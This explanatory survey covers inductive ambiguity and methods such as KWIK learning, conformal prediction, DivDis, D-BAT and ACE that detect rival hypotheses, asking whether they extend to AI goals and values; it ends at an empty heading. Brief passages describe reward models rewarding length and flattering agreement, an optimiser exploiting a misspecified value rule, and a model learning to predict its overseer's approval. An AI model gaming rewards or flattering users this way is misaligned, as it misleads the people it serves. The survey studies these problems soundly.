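# Whether Methods That Detect Ambiguous Features Can Detect Ambiguous Goals and Values

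## When training data fits more than one concept

Inductive ambiguity occurs when training data fits two or more plausible rules that disagree on new cases. Machine-learning researchers usually explain it with a story about tanks. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives a version in which the US army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well after so little training that the researchers grew suspicious. When they checked the photographs, they found that all the Soviet tanks were in sunshine and all the American tanks were under cloud, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

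The story is a parable, and its events probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back decades and finds no primary source. The versions disagree about whether the photographs showed American tanks, Soviet tanks or plywood cutouts, and about whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or an accident in developing the film. The story likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting after a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s that the network under discussion had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Nobody seems to have checked whether he was right. The essay argues that the story exaggerates the danger for modern image networks, which train on large and varied collections of pictures, but accepts that biased datasets are a real problem.

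A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, here photographs, into categories. Its training data consists of examples labelled with the correct category, and training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. A feature is any property of the input that the program can use, such as the shape of a turret or the brightness of the sky. A hypothesis is a candidate rule that maps inputs to labels. The tank data fits at least two hypotheses, one based on the type of tank and one based on brightness. Brightness is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but is not what the trainer meant the classifier to use. It is a complete spurious correlation because it matches the label on every training example, so the two hypotheses can't be distinguished using the labelled photographs alone.

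| Photograph | In the training data? | Verdict by tank type | Verdict by brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny | yes | Soviet | Soviet |
| American tank, cloudy | yes | American | American |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | no | Soviet | American |
| American tank, sunny | no | American | Soviet |

The training data lacks photographs of distinguishing situations, which are cases where the rival hypotheses give different verdicts. This does no harm until the weather changes. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations seen during training and those encountered later, and deploying a system can itself cause one. For example, Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks as American ones after learning that the classifier is in use. Pictures from the new conditions are usually unlabelled data, with no correct answer attached, so a learner may be able to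 detect that conditions have changed but not determine which rule still holds.

Two hypotheses h₁ and h₂ both fit the data when h₁(x) = h₂(x) = y for every training pair (x, y), and they are rivals when h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some new input x. By that test alone, every finite dataset is ambiguous if new inputs remain, because anyone can invent a rule that agrees with all the examples and gives odd outputs on other inputs. The definition therefore requires the hypotheses to be plausible, and deciding which ones are is a large part of the difficulty.

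Medical imaging has better-documented cases than the army does. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting such shortcuts, lists classifiers that identified collapsed lungs from the chest drains used to treat them. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, produced the effect on purpose. They trained networks to diagnose peripheral artery disease using images from two scanners of the same model, and varied how strongly scanner and diagnosis were correlated in the training set. With no correlation, the networks performed consistently on every test set. With a moderate correlation, they did well only where the test set kept or strengthened it, and got worse as it weakened and then reversed. With a perfect correlation, they diagnosed by scanner alone. Even after the team corrected the visible artefacts in the images, a separate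 network could still tell the two scanners apart without error.

### Noticing the gap and asking

Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that could detect that the tank data contains no Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask the user for clarification. They called this task inductive ambiguity identification. All four worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that planned to spend about half its time on the new agenda, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016). Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein had listed the problem slightly earlier in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, where they proposed generating queries that resemble the earlier training data but differ along the neglected dimension.

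A system has to ask for help sparingly. If it abstained on every input, declining to answer or act and referring each case to a person, it would make no mistakes but be useless. In a talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor gave an example of a question worth asking. A classifier trains on pictures of house cats and dogs, and then meets a wild cat. People know that wild cats are cats, but the training set may not contain that fact, so a system that sorts the training pictures very well may still not classify the wild cat as a cat. Taylor wanted the classifier to flag the picture as ambiguous so that its operators could supply labels for what the data had left open.

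The agenda's larger concern was agents, which are systems that pursue goals through a series of actions. Engineers often train an agent to maximise a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions. The intended goal is the goal the designers meant the system to have. In a video game, the score can more or less serve as the reward function. Taylor and colleagues think human values are too complex and context-dependent for that, so a system would have to learn them from examples. It would then face the tank problem again, this time with hypotheses about how good different situations are.

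In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) describes a training set that gives high ratings to happy people and low ratings to people in pointless suffering. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a system that maximises this could start building cheap animatronic figures. Nearly everything in human experience that looks human and seems happy is also about two metres tall and has moral worth, so the examples never separate these properties. Programmers could easily fail to think of including a smiling animatronic with a low rating. Soares therefore wanted the learner to identify dimensions on which the training data gives no information and ask its operators about them. He recognised that the learner might still spend weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and ask whether brains matter only long after the programmers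 had lost interest.

Developers of chatbots already deal with a milder version of this problem. They train a reward model, which is a learned reward function, on people's choices between answers, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. People's choices favour longer answers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that reward models have tracked length independently of quality since the earliest language-model applications. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with an overly agreeable tone. Neither correlation is complete. People sometimes choose the shorter answer, for example, so the labels, unlike the tank photographs, contain at least some evidence against the spurious rule.

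The same problem can arise even when every label is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that learns to say whether code is correct from the labels of an engineer who makes no errors during training. The rules "the code is correct" and "the engineer would call the code correct" both fit the training data perfectly. They give different answers only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

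Taylor and colleagues set an unusually high standard for any solution. They had in mind guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." Standard statistical guarantees are weaker. Conformal prediction, for example, outputs a set of candidate answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, assuming new cases come from much the same source as old ones. Over a thousand decisions, roughly fifty of these sets would omit the right answer. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but in a safety-critical system a single omission could be catastrophic.

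An agent has a further problem because it searches for whatever scores well instead of meeting cases at random. A flawed reward function may give its highest scores in the unusual situations where it is most wrong. Soares cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system optimising some variables will often push the variables its objective leaves out to extreme values. A low error rate in typical situations is therefore weak evidence that the reward function is accurate in unusual ones.

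### The edge of one concept, or two concepts

In active learning, already an established branch of machine learning, the learner chooses which examples a person should label so that it can identify a concept from few labels. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, suspected that recognising an ambiguity is a different problem, and used the tank example to show why. In his version, every picture of the field with hidden tanks was taken in sunshine, and every picture of it without tanks was taken under cloud.

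Brightness is a very simple concept, so the learner will probably find it first. The learner is still unsure where dim ends and bright begins, so it generates random fields of pixels at intermediate brightness and asks the user to classify them. The user doesn't know what is going on, sees no tanks, and answers "not tanks" each time. The learner concludes that only quite sunny images count as tanks.

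Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, every picture without a tank lies below 0.3, and every picture with one lies above 0.7. The learner assumes that a brightness threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 separates the two groups. It always asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval, so each answer halves it. After ten answers of "not tanks", the learner has placed the threshold within 0.0004 of 0.7, but brightness is the wrong concept, and it has learned nothing about tanks.

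Yudkowsky wanted a learner that would notice when more than one concept fits the training data, as people readily do. Someone told that a red strawberry, a red apple and a red cherry belong together, and that a yellow carrot does not, can ask whether the group is red fruits or red objects. Someone looking at the tank photographs could ask which difference mattered, or produce a new picture that distinguishes the candidate concepts. A single picture of a tank under cloud would distinguish them better than any number of grey pixel fields.

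Active learning can also find that picture, but only if the intended concept is already among the learner's hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues describe an active learner that picks out an American tank on a sunny day, gets the label "American", and so rules out brightness. It can do this because "type of tank" was already one of its hypotheses. The learner in Yudkowsky's example has only brightness thresholds as hypotheses, so disagreement among them will never lead it to ask about tanks. The difference therefore lies less in the questioning than in where the rival hypotheses come from. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning starts with a set of hypotheses and abstains when those that still fit the data disagree. Yudkowsky also wondered about blocking the concept already learned and training again to see whether a different one turns up. This resembles diversification methods, which look for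 several classifiers that fit the same labels but differ on new inputs.

### From features to goals

In the tank example, it is easy to see how a learner could find the rival hypotheses, find a photograph on which they differ, and ask a person to label it. It is much less clear whether this approach can work when the hypotheses are about what an AI system should want. Getting a system to pursue the intended goal, once someone has identified it, is a separate problem. There are four main obstacles to identifying it. First, rival goals may recommend the same actions in every ordinary situation and differ only in rare, high-stakes ones. Second, there are too many hypotheses about what people want to list, and the right one may be missing from any set that a learner can actually consider. Third, people may be unable to judge which hypothesis is right, like the engineer reviewing code whose faults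 are too subtle to find. Fourth, it may be unsettled how some of the concepts people use to express their values apply to new kinds of cases, so even a perfectly informed person would have no existing answer to give.

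## Learners that ask when their hypotheses disagree

KWIK learning is a formal model of a learner that abstains instead of guessing. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) designed it in *Knows What It Knows* for agents that explore unfamiliar surroundings. Their first example is an agent looking for the lowest-cost of three routes through a network. It takes the middle route, fits a simple formula to the costs it observes, and estimates 13 for that route and 14 for each of the others. It then takes the middle route forever, although the top one costs only 12. A KWIK learner would work out which costs its data already determine. They don't determine the top route's cost, so the agent would try that route and discover that its cost is lower.

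The learner starts with a set of hypotheses H, called its hypothesis class. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner either answers or abstains. If it abstains, it receives the correct label. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the number of abstentions has to stay within a fixed limit. For a finite H and labels without errors, Li and colleagues give a simple procedure:

1. Keep every hypothesis that fits all the labels so far.
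2. When an input arrives, compute the verdict of each remaining hypothesis.
3. If the verdicts all agree, give that answer.
4. If they differ, abstain and obtain the correct label.
5. Delete every hypothesis that the label refutes.

Suppose the training photographs show every Soviet tank in sunshine and from the front, and every American tank under cloud and from the side. Three hypotheses fit these photographs: the label depends on the type of tank, on brightness, or on camera angle. The learner then receives four new images.

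| New image | Tank type | Brightness | Camera angle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Soviet, sunny, front | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | Answers "Soviet" |
| 2. Soviet, cloudy, front | Soviet | American | Soviet | Abstains; the label "Soviet" refutes brightness |
| 3. American, sunny, side | American | deleted | American | Answers "American" |
| 4. American, cloudy, front | American | deleted | Soviet | Abstains; the label "American" refutes camera angle |

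Tank type is the only hypothesis left, so the learner will label every later image without asking. It has abstained twice, which is the most that any sequence of images could have caused. The learner abstains only when at least two remaining hypotheses disagree, so the label it then receives rules out at least one of them. A correct label never rules out the correct hypothesis, so a learner that starts with |H| hypotheses can abstain at most |H| − 1 times.

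The learner also never gives a wrong answer, because it answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and the correct one is among them. This depends on H containing the correct hypothesis from the start, an assumption called realizability, and on the labels being right. When labels are noisy, a single label cannot refute a hypothesis. Li and colleagues work out the simplest case, estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. For an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence, their formula allows about 740 abstentions, all on the same question.

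### Waiting for questions or choosing them

The argument holds for images that arrive in any order and from any source, including an opponent who picks them to cause trouble. This is the method's main strength, because the learner needs no advance sample of the new situation. If the Soviets begin disguising their tanks after the classifier is in use, the learner can abstain on the first disguised tank it meets, provided its hypotheses disagree about it. Some other approaches to distribution shift need more information in advance. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes one called PQ learning, in which the learner receives a batch of unlabelled test examples before it classifies any of them. A KWIK learner doesn't need the batch, but it does need someone to supply the label when it abstains,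 and a situation in which it is safe to wait.

An active learner can need far fewer questions than a KWIK learner, which doesn't choose the pictures it sees. Yudkowsky's learner would need only ten questions to identify the correct brightness threshold among a thousand by always asking about the midpoint of those remaining. For a KWIK learner, if the correct threshold is the highest and each picture is just bright enough to pass one more threshold than the last, every label rules out only one hypothesis, and the learner abstains 999 times.

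The efficient active learner needs suitable pictures to ask about. According to Taylor and colleagues, modern active learning usually assumes either a very simple hypothesis class or test examples drawn independently from a distribution that the learner can access during training. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) connects asking with abstaining under a fixed distribution. An active learner can go through a stream of unlabelled examples and request a label wherever an abstaining classifier would decline to answer. The paper proves that if the classifier's abstention rate falls quickly, the active learner needs exponentially fewer labels, and vice versa. This holds even when no hypothesis is perfect. But if the stream contains no Soviet tanks under cloud, a learner that picks its questions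 from the stream will not ask about one before deployment.

An active learner could make up its own examples instead. But jessicat (2016) points out in *Reliable prediction* that the most ambiguous questions may be "weird", like the grey pixel fields in Yudkowsky's example, rather than informative. Drawing the questions from a realistic model of what people might ask would partly fix this, though it again requires knowing in advance what future inputs will look like.

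### Why a 95% guarantee is too weak

A conformal predictor tests each possible label by measuring how unusual the new example would be, compared with earlier ones, if it had that label. It discards the label if the example would be among the most unusual 5%, and outputs the set of labels that remain. An ambiguous picture might get both "Soviet" and "American", which an operator could treat as a request for help.

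The 95% guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. The newest example is then no more likely to be unusual than any other. A run of sunny Soviet tanks followed by cloudy ones violates exchangeability. If its measure of unusualness relies on brightness, the predictor may output only "American" for a Soviet tank under cloud, with no sign of doubt.

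Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is only an average over all cases. If 2% of the pictures are distinguishing situations, the predictor could leave out the right label in every one of them and still achieve 95% coverage overall. Higher coverage doesn't solve the problem for a system that makes many decisions. If coverage is 99.99% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 10,000 decisions is about 63%.

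*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) expresses the difference in terms of penalties. If the learner sees a label every time, KWIK is the special case in which the penalty is infinite for an error and finite for an abstention. This is reasonable when one error would be a disaster, but for other decisions it makes the learner abstain too often.

### The cost of never being wrong

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives an example in which avoiding mistakes can require an extreme number of abstentions. Each input is a string of n binary digits, and each hypothesis labels exactly one string positive and all the others negative. A learner that is allowed to err can answer "negative" until it makes a mistake, which identifies the correct hypothesis. A KWIK learner isn't allowed to make that mistake, so it has to abstain on every new string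 until it finds the positive one. With twenty digits, it may abstain 1,048,575 times to avoid a single error.

In general, allowing one mistake greatly reduces how often a learner must abstain. Sayedi and colleagues' learner counts how many remaining hypotheses favour each label. If only a few favour the minority label, it answers with the majority, because being wrong would leave only those few hypotheses to sort out. Otherwise it abstains, and the correct label then eliminates many hypotheses whichever label it is. A refined version needs about √(2|H|) abstentions, which for the thousand brightness thresholds means about 45 instead of 999. Allowing a mistake is worthwhile unless that mistake is catastrophic. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that when errors are irreparable, a learner must in general either ask constantly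 or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

Some infinite classes are manageable too. Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of d features with unknown weights, which could take infinitely many values. Without noise, the learner abstains only when a new input isn't a linear combination of inputs it has already seen, which can happen at most d times. The number of abstentions depends on how much each label reveals about the answers to other inputs. Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few dimensions. Neural networks are much richer than either, and so, presumably, is any realistic set of hypotheses about what people value.

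### When the correct hypothesis is missing

Realizability is the more dangerous assumption because the learner may be unable to notice that it is false. Without tank type, the learner in the earlier example has only two hypotheses, brightness and camera angle. It answers the first image correctly. It abstains on the second, and the label "Soviet" rules out brightness. Camera angle is the only hypothesis left, so there can be no more disagreement and the learner will never abstain again. It gets the third image right by luck. The fourth shows an American tank from the front, and the learner wrongly answers "Soviet".

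Li and colleagues' procedure does check whether the correct hypothesis is missing from H, which must be so if the labels have refuted every hypothesis. With only two possible labels, however, this can't happen once some hypothesis has fitted the training data. The learner asks for a label only when its remaining hypotheses disagree, so whichever label it receives, at least one of them predicted it. That hypothesis survives, and the learner treats it as correct. A person reviewing the learner's answers could notice the mistake on the fourth image, but in KWIK the learner receives labels only when it abstains.

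Li and colleagues left the unrealizable case as an open problem. One response is to allow for exceptions. Suppose the learner has a single hypothesis, which is correct except on at most one unknown image. A learner that may never err has to abstain on every new image, since any of them could be the exception. If the exception never turns up, the learner abstains forever. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) generalize this in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. They prove that if the best hypothesis can be wrong on up to l inputs, an adversary can force a learner that guarantees fewer than l mistakes to abstain without limit, even when the class contains only one hypothesis. For finite classes, accepting l mistakes makes the number of abstentions finite.

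Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, study learners that are "agnostic", meaning they don't assume realizability, and allow the best hypothesis to be slightly wrong everywhere. They find that learning can then become substantially slower even for simple problems. Taylor and colleagues write that even for linear rules, the number of labels a person must supply may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If it doubled with each dimension, thirty dimensions would require over a billion labels, compared with thirty in the realizable case without noise.

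The same difficulty appears in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees its reward. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) reports earlier proofs that, because of a small error in a linear model, a learner can need a number of trials exponential in the number of dimensions to find an action as good as the model's accuracy allows. The number of trials need not be exponential when only a few features matter. That could well be true of tank photographs, but it is a further assumption about the right answer.

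### Results from 2026

Recent work still allows arbitrary inputs but no longer requires zero errors. In a model that Surbhi Goel and colleagues introduced in 2023, ordinary inputs are drawn at random from one distribution, and an adversary mixes in any number of others. The learner can't tell which are which. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary. The learner in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) answers only when it can certify that a mistake would narrow down its hypotheses by a set amount.

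Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, show that such learners can keep both mistakes and needless abstentions to a shrinking fraction of all inputs without knowing the ordinary distribution in advance. They also prove that, for one very simple hypothesis class, T inputs and any α from 0 to 1, some adversary forces an average of at least T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions. The case that matters most for safety is α = 0, where a learner that averages fewer than 1/32 of a mistake over the whole run must, against some adversary, abstain needlessly on at least half of the inputs on average.

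A learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can do much better than KWIK can in the worst case. Blanchard and colleagues give one that, for the simplest kind of class, makes at most 48 mistakes on a million inputs and abstains needlessly no more than twice on average. The bound on mistakes rises in proportion to the richness of the class. However, 48 mistakes are still too many if any one of them could be catastrophic, and the result assumes realizability.

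*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops that assumption and allows arbitrary labels. Over T inputs, for linear classifiers and some neural networks, the learner makes at most about T^(2/3) more mistakes than the best hypothesis in its class and about T^(2/3) needless abstentions, ignoring factors that depend on the class. For a million inputs, each figure is around 10,000. This avoids the exponential bound of agnostic KWIK, but it only guarantees performance relative to the best hypothesis in the class. If that hypothesis classifies by brightness, the learner can misclassify every tank that the hypothesis misclassifies and still meet the guarantee.

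## Finding rival classifiers behind a spurious feature

A KWIK learner has to start with a list of hypotheses, but ordinary neural network training produces only one. Diversification methods produce several that fit the same labels. A person then labels a few new inputs on which these hypotheses disagree, to find out which is right. Nobody has to think of features such as "brightness" or "tank type" in advance. Unlike KWIK, these methods need unlabelled examples from the new conditions before deployment, and they offer no guarantee against mistakes.

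### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules and neglect complex ones that predict the labels equally well, a tendency called simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 demonstration by Shah and colleagues. Each input combined a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset with a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit. Larger networks and ensembles (groups of separately trained networks) had the same problem.

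Simplicity affects how easily a network can extract a feature from the input. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) cites work showing that the feature a network relies on depends both on this "availability" and on how reliably the feature predicts the training labels. In the tank photographs, brightness and tank type predict the labels equally well, but brightness is much easier to extract.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as data compression. The best hypothesis is the one with the shortest total description, counting both the rule and a list correcting the labels the rule gets wrong. Suppose a brightness rule takes 100 bits to write down and a tank-type rule takes 10,000. If brightness gave the wrong label for 1% of the photographs, the corrections would add about 0.08 bits per photograph, and the tank-type rule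 would have the shorter total description after about 120,000 photographs. Under a complete spurious correlation, the brightness rule needs no corrections, so its description stays shorter however many photographs the army collects. Kasetty and colleagues found that real networks moved from simple to complex features in the order their theory predicts, though only on a partly synthetic benchmark.

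Changing the training procedure can weaken the bias, but this doesn't reliably help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two optimisers, which are methods for adjusting a network's parameters. A network trained with Muon learns several features at a more even rate than one trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. In a test with digits and a spurious pixel, Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature.

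A single network's uncertainty also cannot show that it has learned the wrong feature. Many active learning methods request labels for the inputs their current classifier is least certain about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this fails under spurious correlations, because once a classifier has learned the spurious feature, its certainty depends on that feature too.

Yudkowsky's idea of blocking a learned concept and training again left open how to block it. One option is to train a second classifier with a penalty for agreeing with the first. But both classifiers should give the correct answers on the labelled photographs, which means they have to agree there, so the penalty has to apply to unlabelled photographs.

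### DivDis: making the answers independent

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced a method of this kind, called DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It uses one neural network with several heads. A head is a final layer that turns the features computed by the rest of the network into an answer, so each head acts as a separate classifier. Training minimises a total loss with three parts:

loss = Σᵢ fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ balance(fᵢ)

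Here fᵢ is the classifier that head i computes, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the second and third parts. The first part measures each head's errors on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

MI(f₁, f₂) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

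The sum runs over every pair of answers a and b, and p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled inputs that receive those two answers. Suppose each of two heads calls half the unlabelled photographs "Soviet". If the heads always agree, their mutual information is 1 bit. If they agree on exactly half the photographs, it is 0, because knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. This happens when one head classifies by tank type, the other by brightness, and the four combinations of tank and weather are equally common.

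Two heads that always give opposite answers also have a mutual information of 1 bit, which is partly why Lee and colleagues chose this measure. A head could disagree with a brightness classifier on every new photograph by computing brightness and reversing the answer, but this would reveal nothing about tanks. A head that called every unlabelled photograph "Soviet" would also be useless, yet it would have no mutual information with any other head. The third part of the DivDis loss therefore penalises heads whose overall proportions of answers differ from those expected, such as the proportions in the labelled data.

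To choose a head after training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how strongly the heads disagree, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. In the digit-and-photograph task, a single label was enough to identify the better of two heads. A person can sometimes choose without new labels by using a program that highlights the part of an image each head relies on. If one head relies on the digit and the other on the photograph of the truck, someone who knows the task is about vehicles can pick the second.

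The main test used Waterbirds, a set of images in which researchers pasted birds onto backgrounds. Lee and colleagues used labelled data that showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, and unlabelled data that mixed all four combinations. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination a classifier handled worst. Ordinary training scored 7.0% and DivDis scored 82.4%. Training two networks separately and choosing the better one in the same way reached only 36.0%, so the penalty was essential. With four labels from the new conditions, DivDis also beat two methods that retrained a network on 128 labels.

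The gain was much smaller in a medical example. Like other classifiers for collapsed lungs, an ordinary network trained on a large chest X-ray collection relied partly on the drains used in treatment. DivDis raised the score on patients without drains from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even this gain depended on knowing the spurious feature in advance, because the researchers chose unlabelled images so that half showed drains and half did not.

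### D-BAT: disagreement everywhere

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method at about the same time and described it in *Agree to Disagree*. Their method, D-BAT, trains separate networks one after another. The first trains normally and will probably learn the simplest feature. The second must fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled data. For each unlabelled input, D-BAT adds the penalty

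−log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks would give different labels if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both networks are 90% confident that a tank is Soviet, this probability is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second is instead 90% confident that the tank is American, the probability rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. The penalty reaches zero only when the networks disagree with complete confidence on every unlabelled input.

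Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in a simplified problem with two features, this makes the second network learn the feature the first one did not use. The proof relies on unlabelled inputs in which the features conflict. In experiments with coloured digits, where colour predicted the label perfectly in training, accuracy on randomly coloured digits rose from 12.3% to 90.2%. On the digit-and-photograph task, it rose from 50.0% (chance) to 73.3%.

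The unlabelled images don't have to show the same objects as the test images, but it helps if they do. When Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the unlabelled cars and trucks with other CIFAR-10 categories, such as frogs and cats, accuracy on cars and trucks reached only 58.0%. They also warn that poorly chosen unlabelled data can add a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images look obviously different from the labelled ones, the second network can detect which set an image belongs to, then match the first network's predictions on labelled images and reverse them on unlabelled ones. It then meets both requirements without learning a new feature.

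### ACE: disagreement on only part of the data

Suppose that a tank's type and the photograph's brightness point to different labels in only 10 of 100 unlabelled photographs. If one head had correctly learned tank type and the other brightness, they would agree on the other 90. D-BAT would penalise each of those agreements. DivDis would also penalise this pair, because with evenly balanced labels their mutual information would be 0.53 bits instead of zero. Both methods would therefore push the heads away from the correct pair of classifiers.

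Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) designed ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, to avoid this. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, they define the mix rate as the share of unlabelled inputs on which at least two of the concepts being learned disagree. In the example it is 10%. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, and ACE requires disagreement only on that share of the data. With two heads and a bound of 10%, each round of training on the 100 photographs works as follows:

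1. Train both heads to give the correct answers on the labelled photographs.
2. For each unlabelled photograph, compute the probability that head 1 says "Soviet" and head 2 says "American", by multiplying the two probabilities.
3. Select the five photographs with the highest result, and train head 1 towards "Soviet" and head 2 towards "American" on them.
4. Do the same for the five photographs most likely to get the opposite pair of answers.
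5. Apply no penalty to the other photographs.

The loss for each selected photograph in step 3 is −log p₁(Soviet) − log p₂(American). If head 1 gives "Soviet" a probability of 0.6 and head 2 gives it 0.4, the probability that they disagree in this direction is 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. When training has moved the heads' probabilities for "Soviet" to 0.95 and 0.05, the loss is 0.10. ACE starts from small accidental differences between the heads and enlarges them where they are already greatest. In practice, it uses small batches of data and raises the bound gradually from zero.

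Training the heads to disagree confidently also discourages boundaries that run through the middle of a cluster of similar inputs, because a classifier would be unsure about many of those inputs. Daniels and colleagues assume that the concepts people use also have few inputs near their boundaries. If so, ACE should favour recognisable concepts, such as bird type and background, over mixtures of the two.

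Daniels and colleagues prove that a correct pair of classifiers receives no ACE penalty as long as the assumed rate of each type of disagreement is no higher than its true rate. For DivDis, a correct pair avoids the mutual-information penalty only if the concepts are statistically independent on the unlabelled data, which with balanced labels means a mix rate of 50%. For D-BAT, the mix rate must be 100%. ACE's guarantee is fairly weak, because incorrect pairs may also avoid the penalty. Daniels and colleagues note that ordinary training meets it too, since it has no disagreement penalty.

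#### Benchmarks and results

They compared the three methods on six tasks, each with a complete spurious correlation in the labelled data:

| Task | Intended feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a plane | one coordinate | the other coordinate |
| Clothing joined to digits | tops or bottoms | 0 or 1 |
| Vehicles joined to digits | car or truck | 0 or 1 |
| Waterbirds | type of bird | land or water background |
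| CelebA, photographs of celebrities | hair colour | gender |
| MultiNLI, pairs of sentences | whether the sentences contradict each other | presence of negation words |

For each task they varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% and measured how well the two heads recovered both features. Across all six tasks, ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the mix rate was also 10% and got worse as the rate rose. ACE with a bound of 50% did best at mix rates of 50% and above, but poorly below that. This is expected because if only 10 of 100 photographs contain a real conflict, a bound of 50% forces the heads to disagree on at least 40 others. Of the mix rates tested, DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and each got worse away from its best rate.

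D-BAT also had low typical accuracy across all mix rates. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to tasks in which neither feature is much simpler than the other. In those tasks, the first network may learn a mixture of both features, and training the second network to disagree with that mixture doesn't lead it to either feature. D-BAT therefore depends on simplicity bias to separate the features, even though it was designed to overcome that bias.

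Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on the original Waterbirds data, where the correlation is strong but incomplete. About 5% of the training images show a bird against the "wrong" background. The labels gave only the type of bird, and the table shows how accurately the methods identified each feature:

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
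| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's clearest advantage is in recovering the background, the feature nobody had labelled. Its lead over DivDis on birds is within the variation between training runs. The D-BAT figures are also open to question, because Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% bird accuracy on Waterbirds with their own settings. ACE did much worse with a bound of 10% than with a bound of 50%, so choosing the wrong bound can hurt performance more than using DivDis instead of ACE.

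#### Choosing the bound

Users won't usually know the true mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with a range of bounds on the rate and watching its loss on held-out data. The loss should stay low until the bound passes the true rate, when ACE starts to require disagreement on inputs where the correct concepts agree. This worked very well on the artificial image tasks and moderately well on Waterbirds and CelebA. However, they used the true mix rates and test results to choose the cut-off for an acceptable loss, so that cut-off may not carry over to other data.

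Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE is sensitive to the bound and that they set it in an ad hoc way. The heads can also fit all the labelled data but disagree because of an unrelated feature, much like the shortcut that Pagliardini and colleagues describe. Daniels and colleagues suggest penalising differences between the network's internal representations of labelled and unlabelled inputs, but leave this to future work. ACE's developers have also applied it to detecting tampered measurements and to a learned goal in the video game CoinRun.

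### How the unlabelled data changes the result

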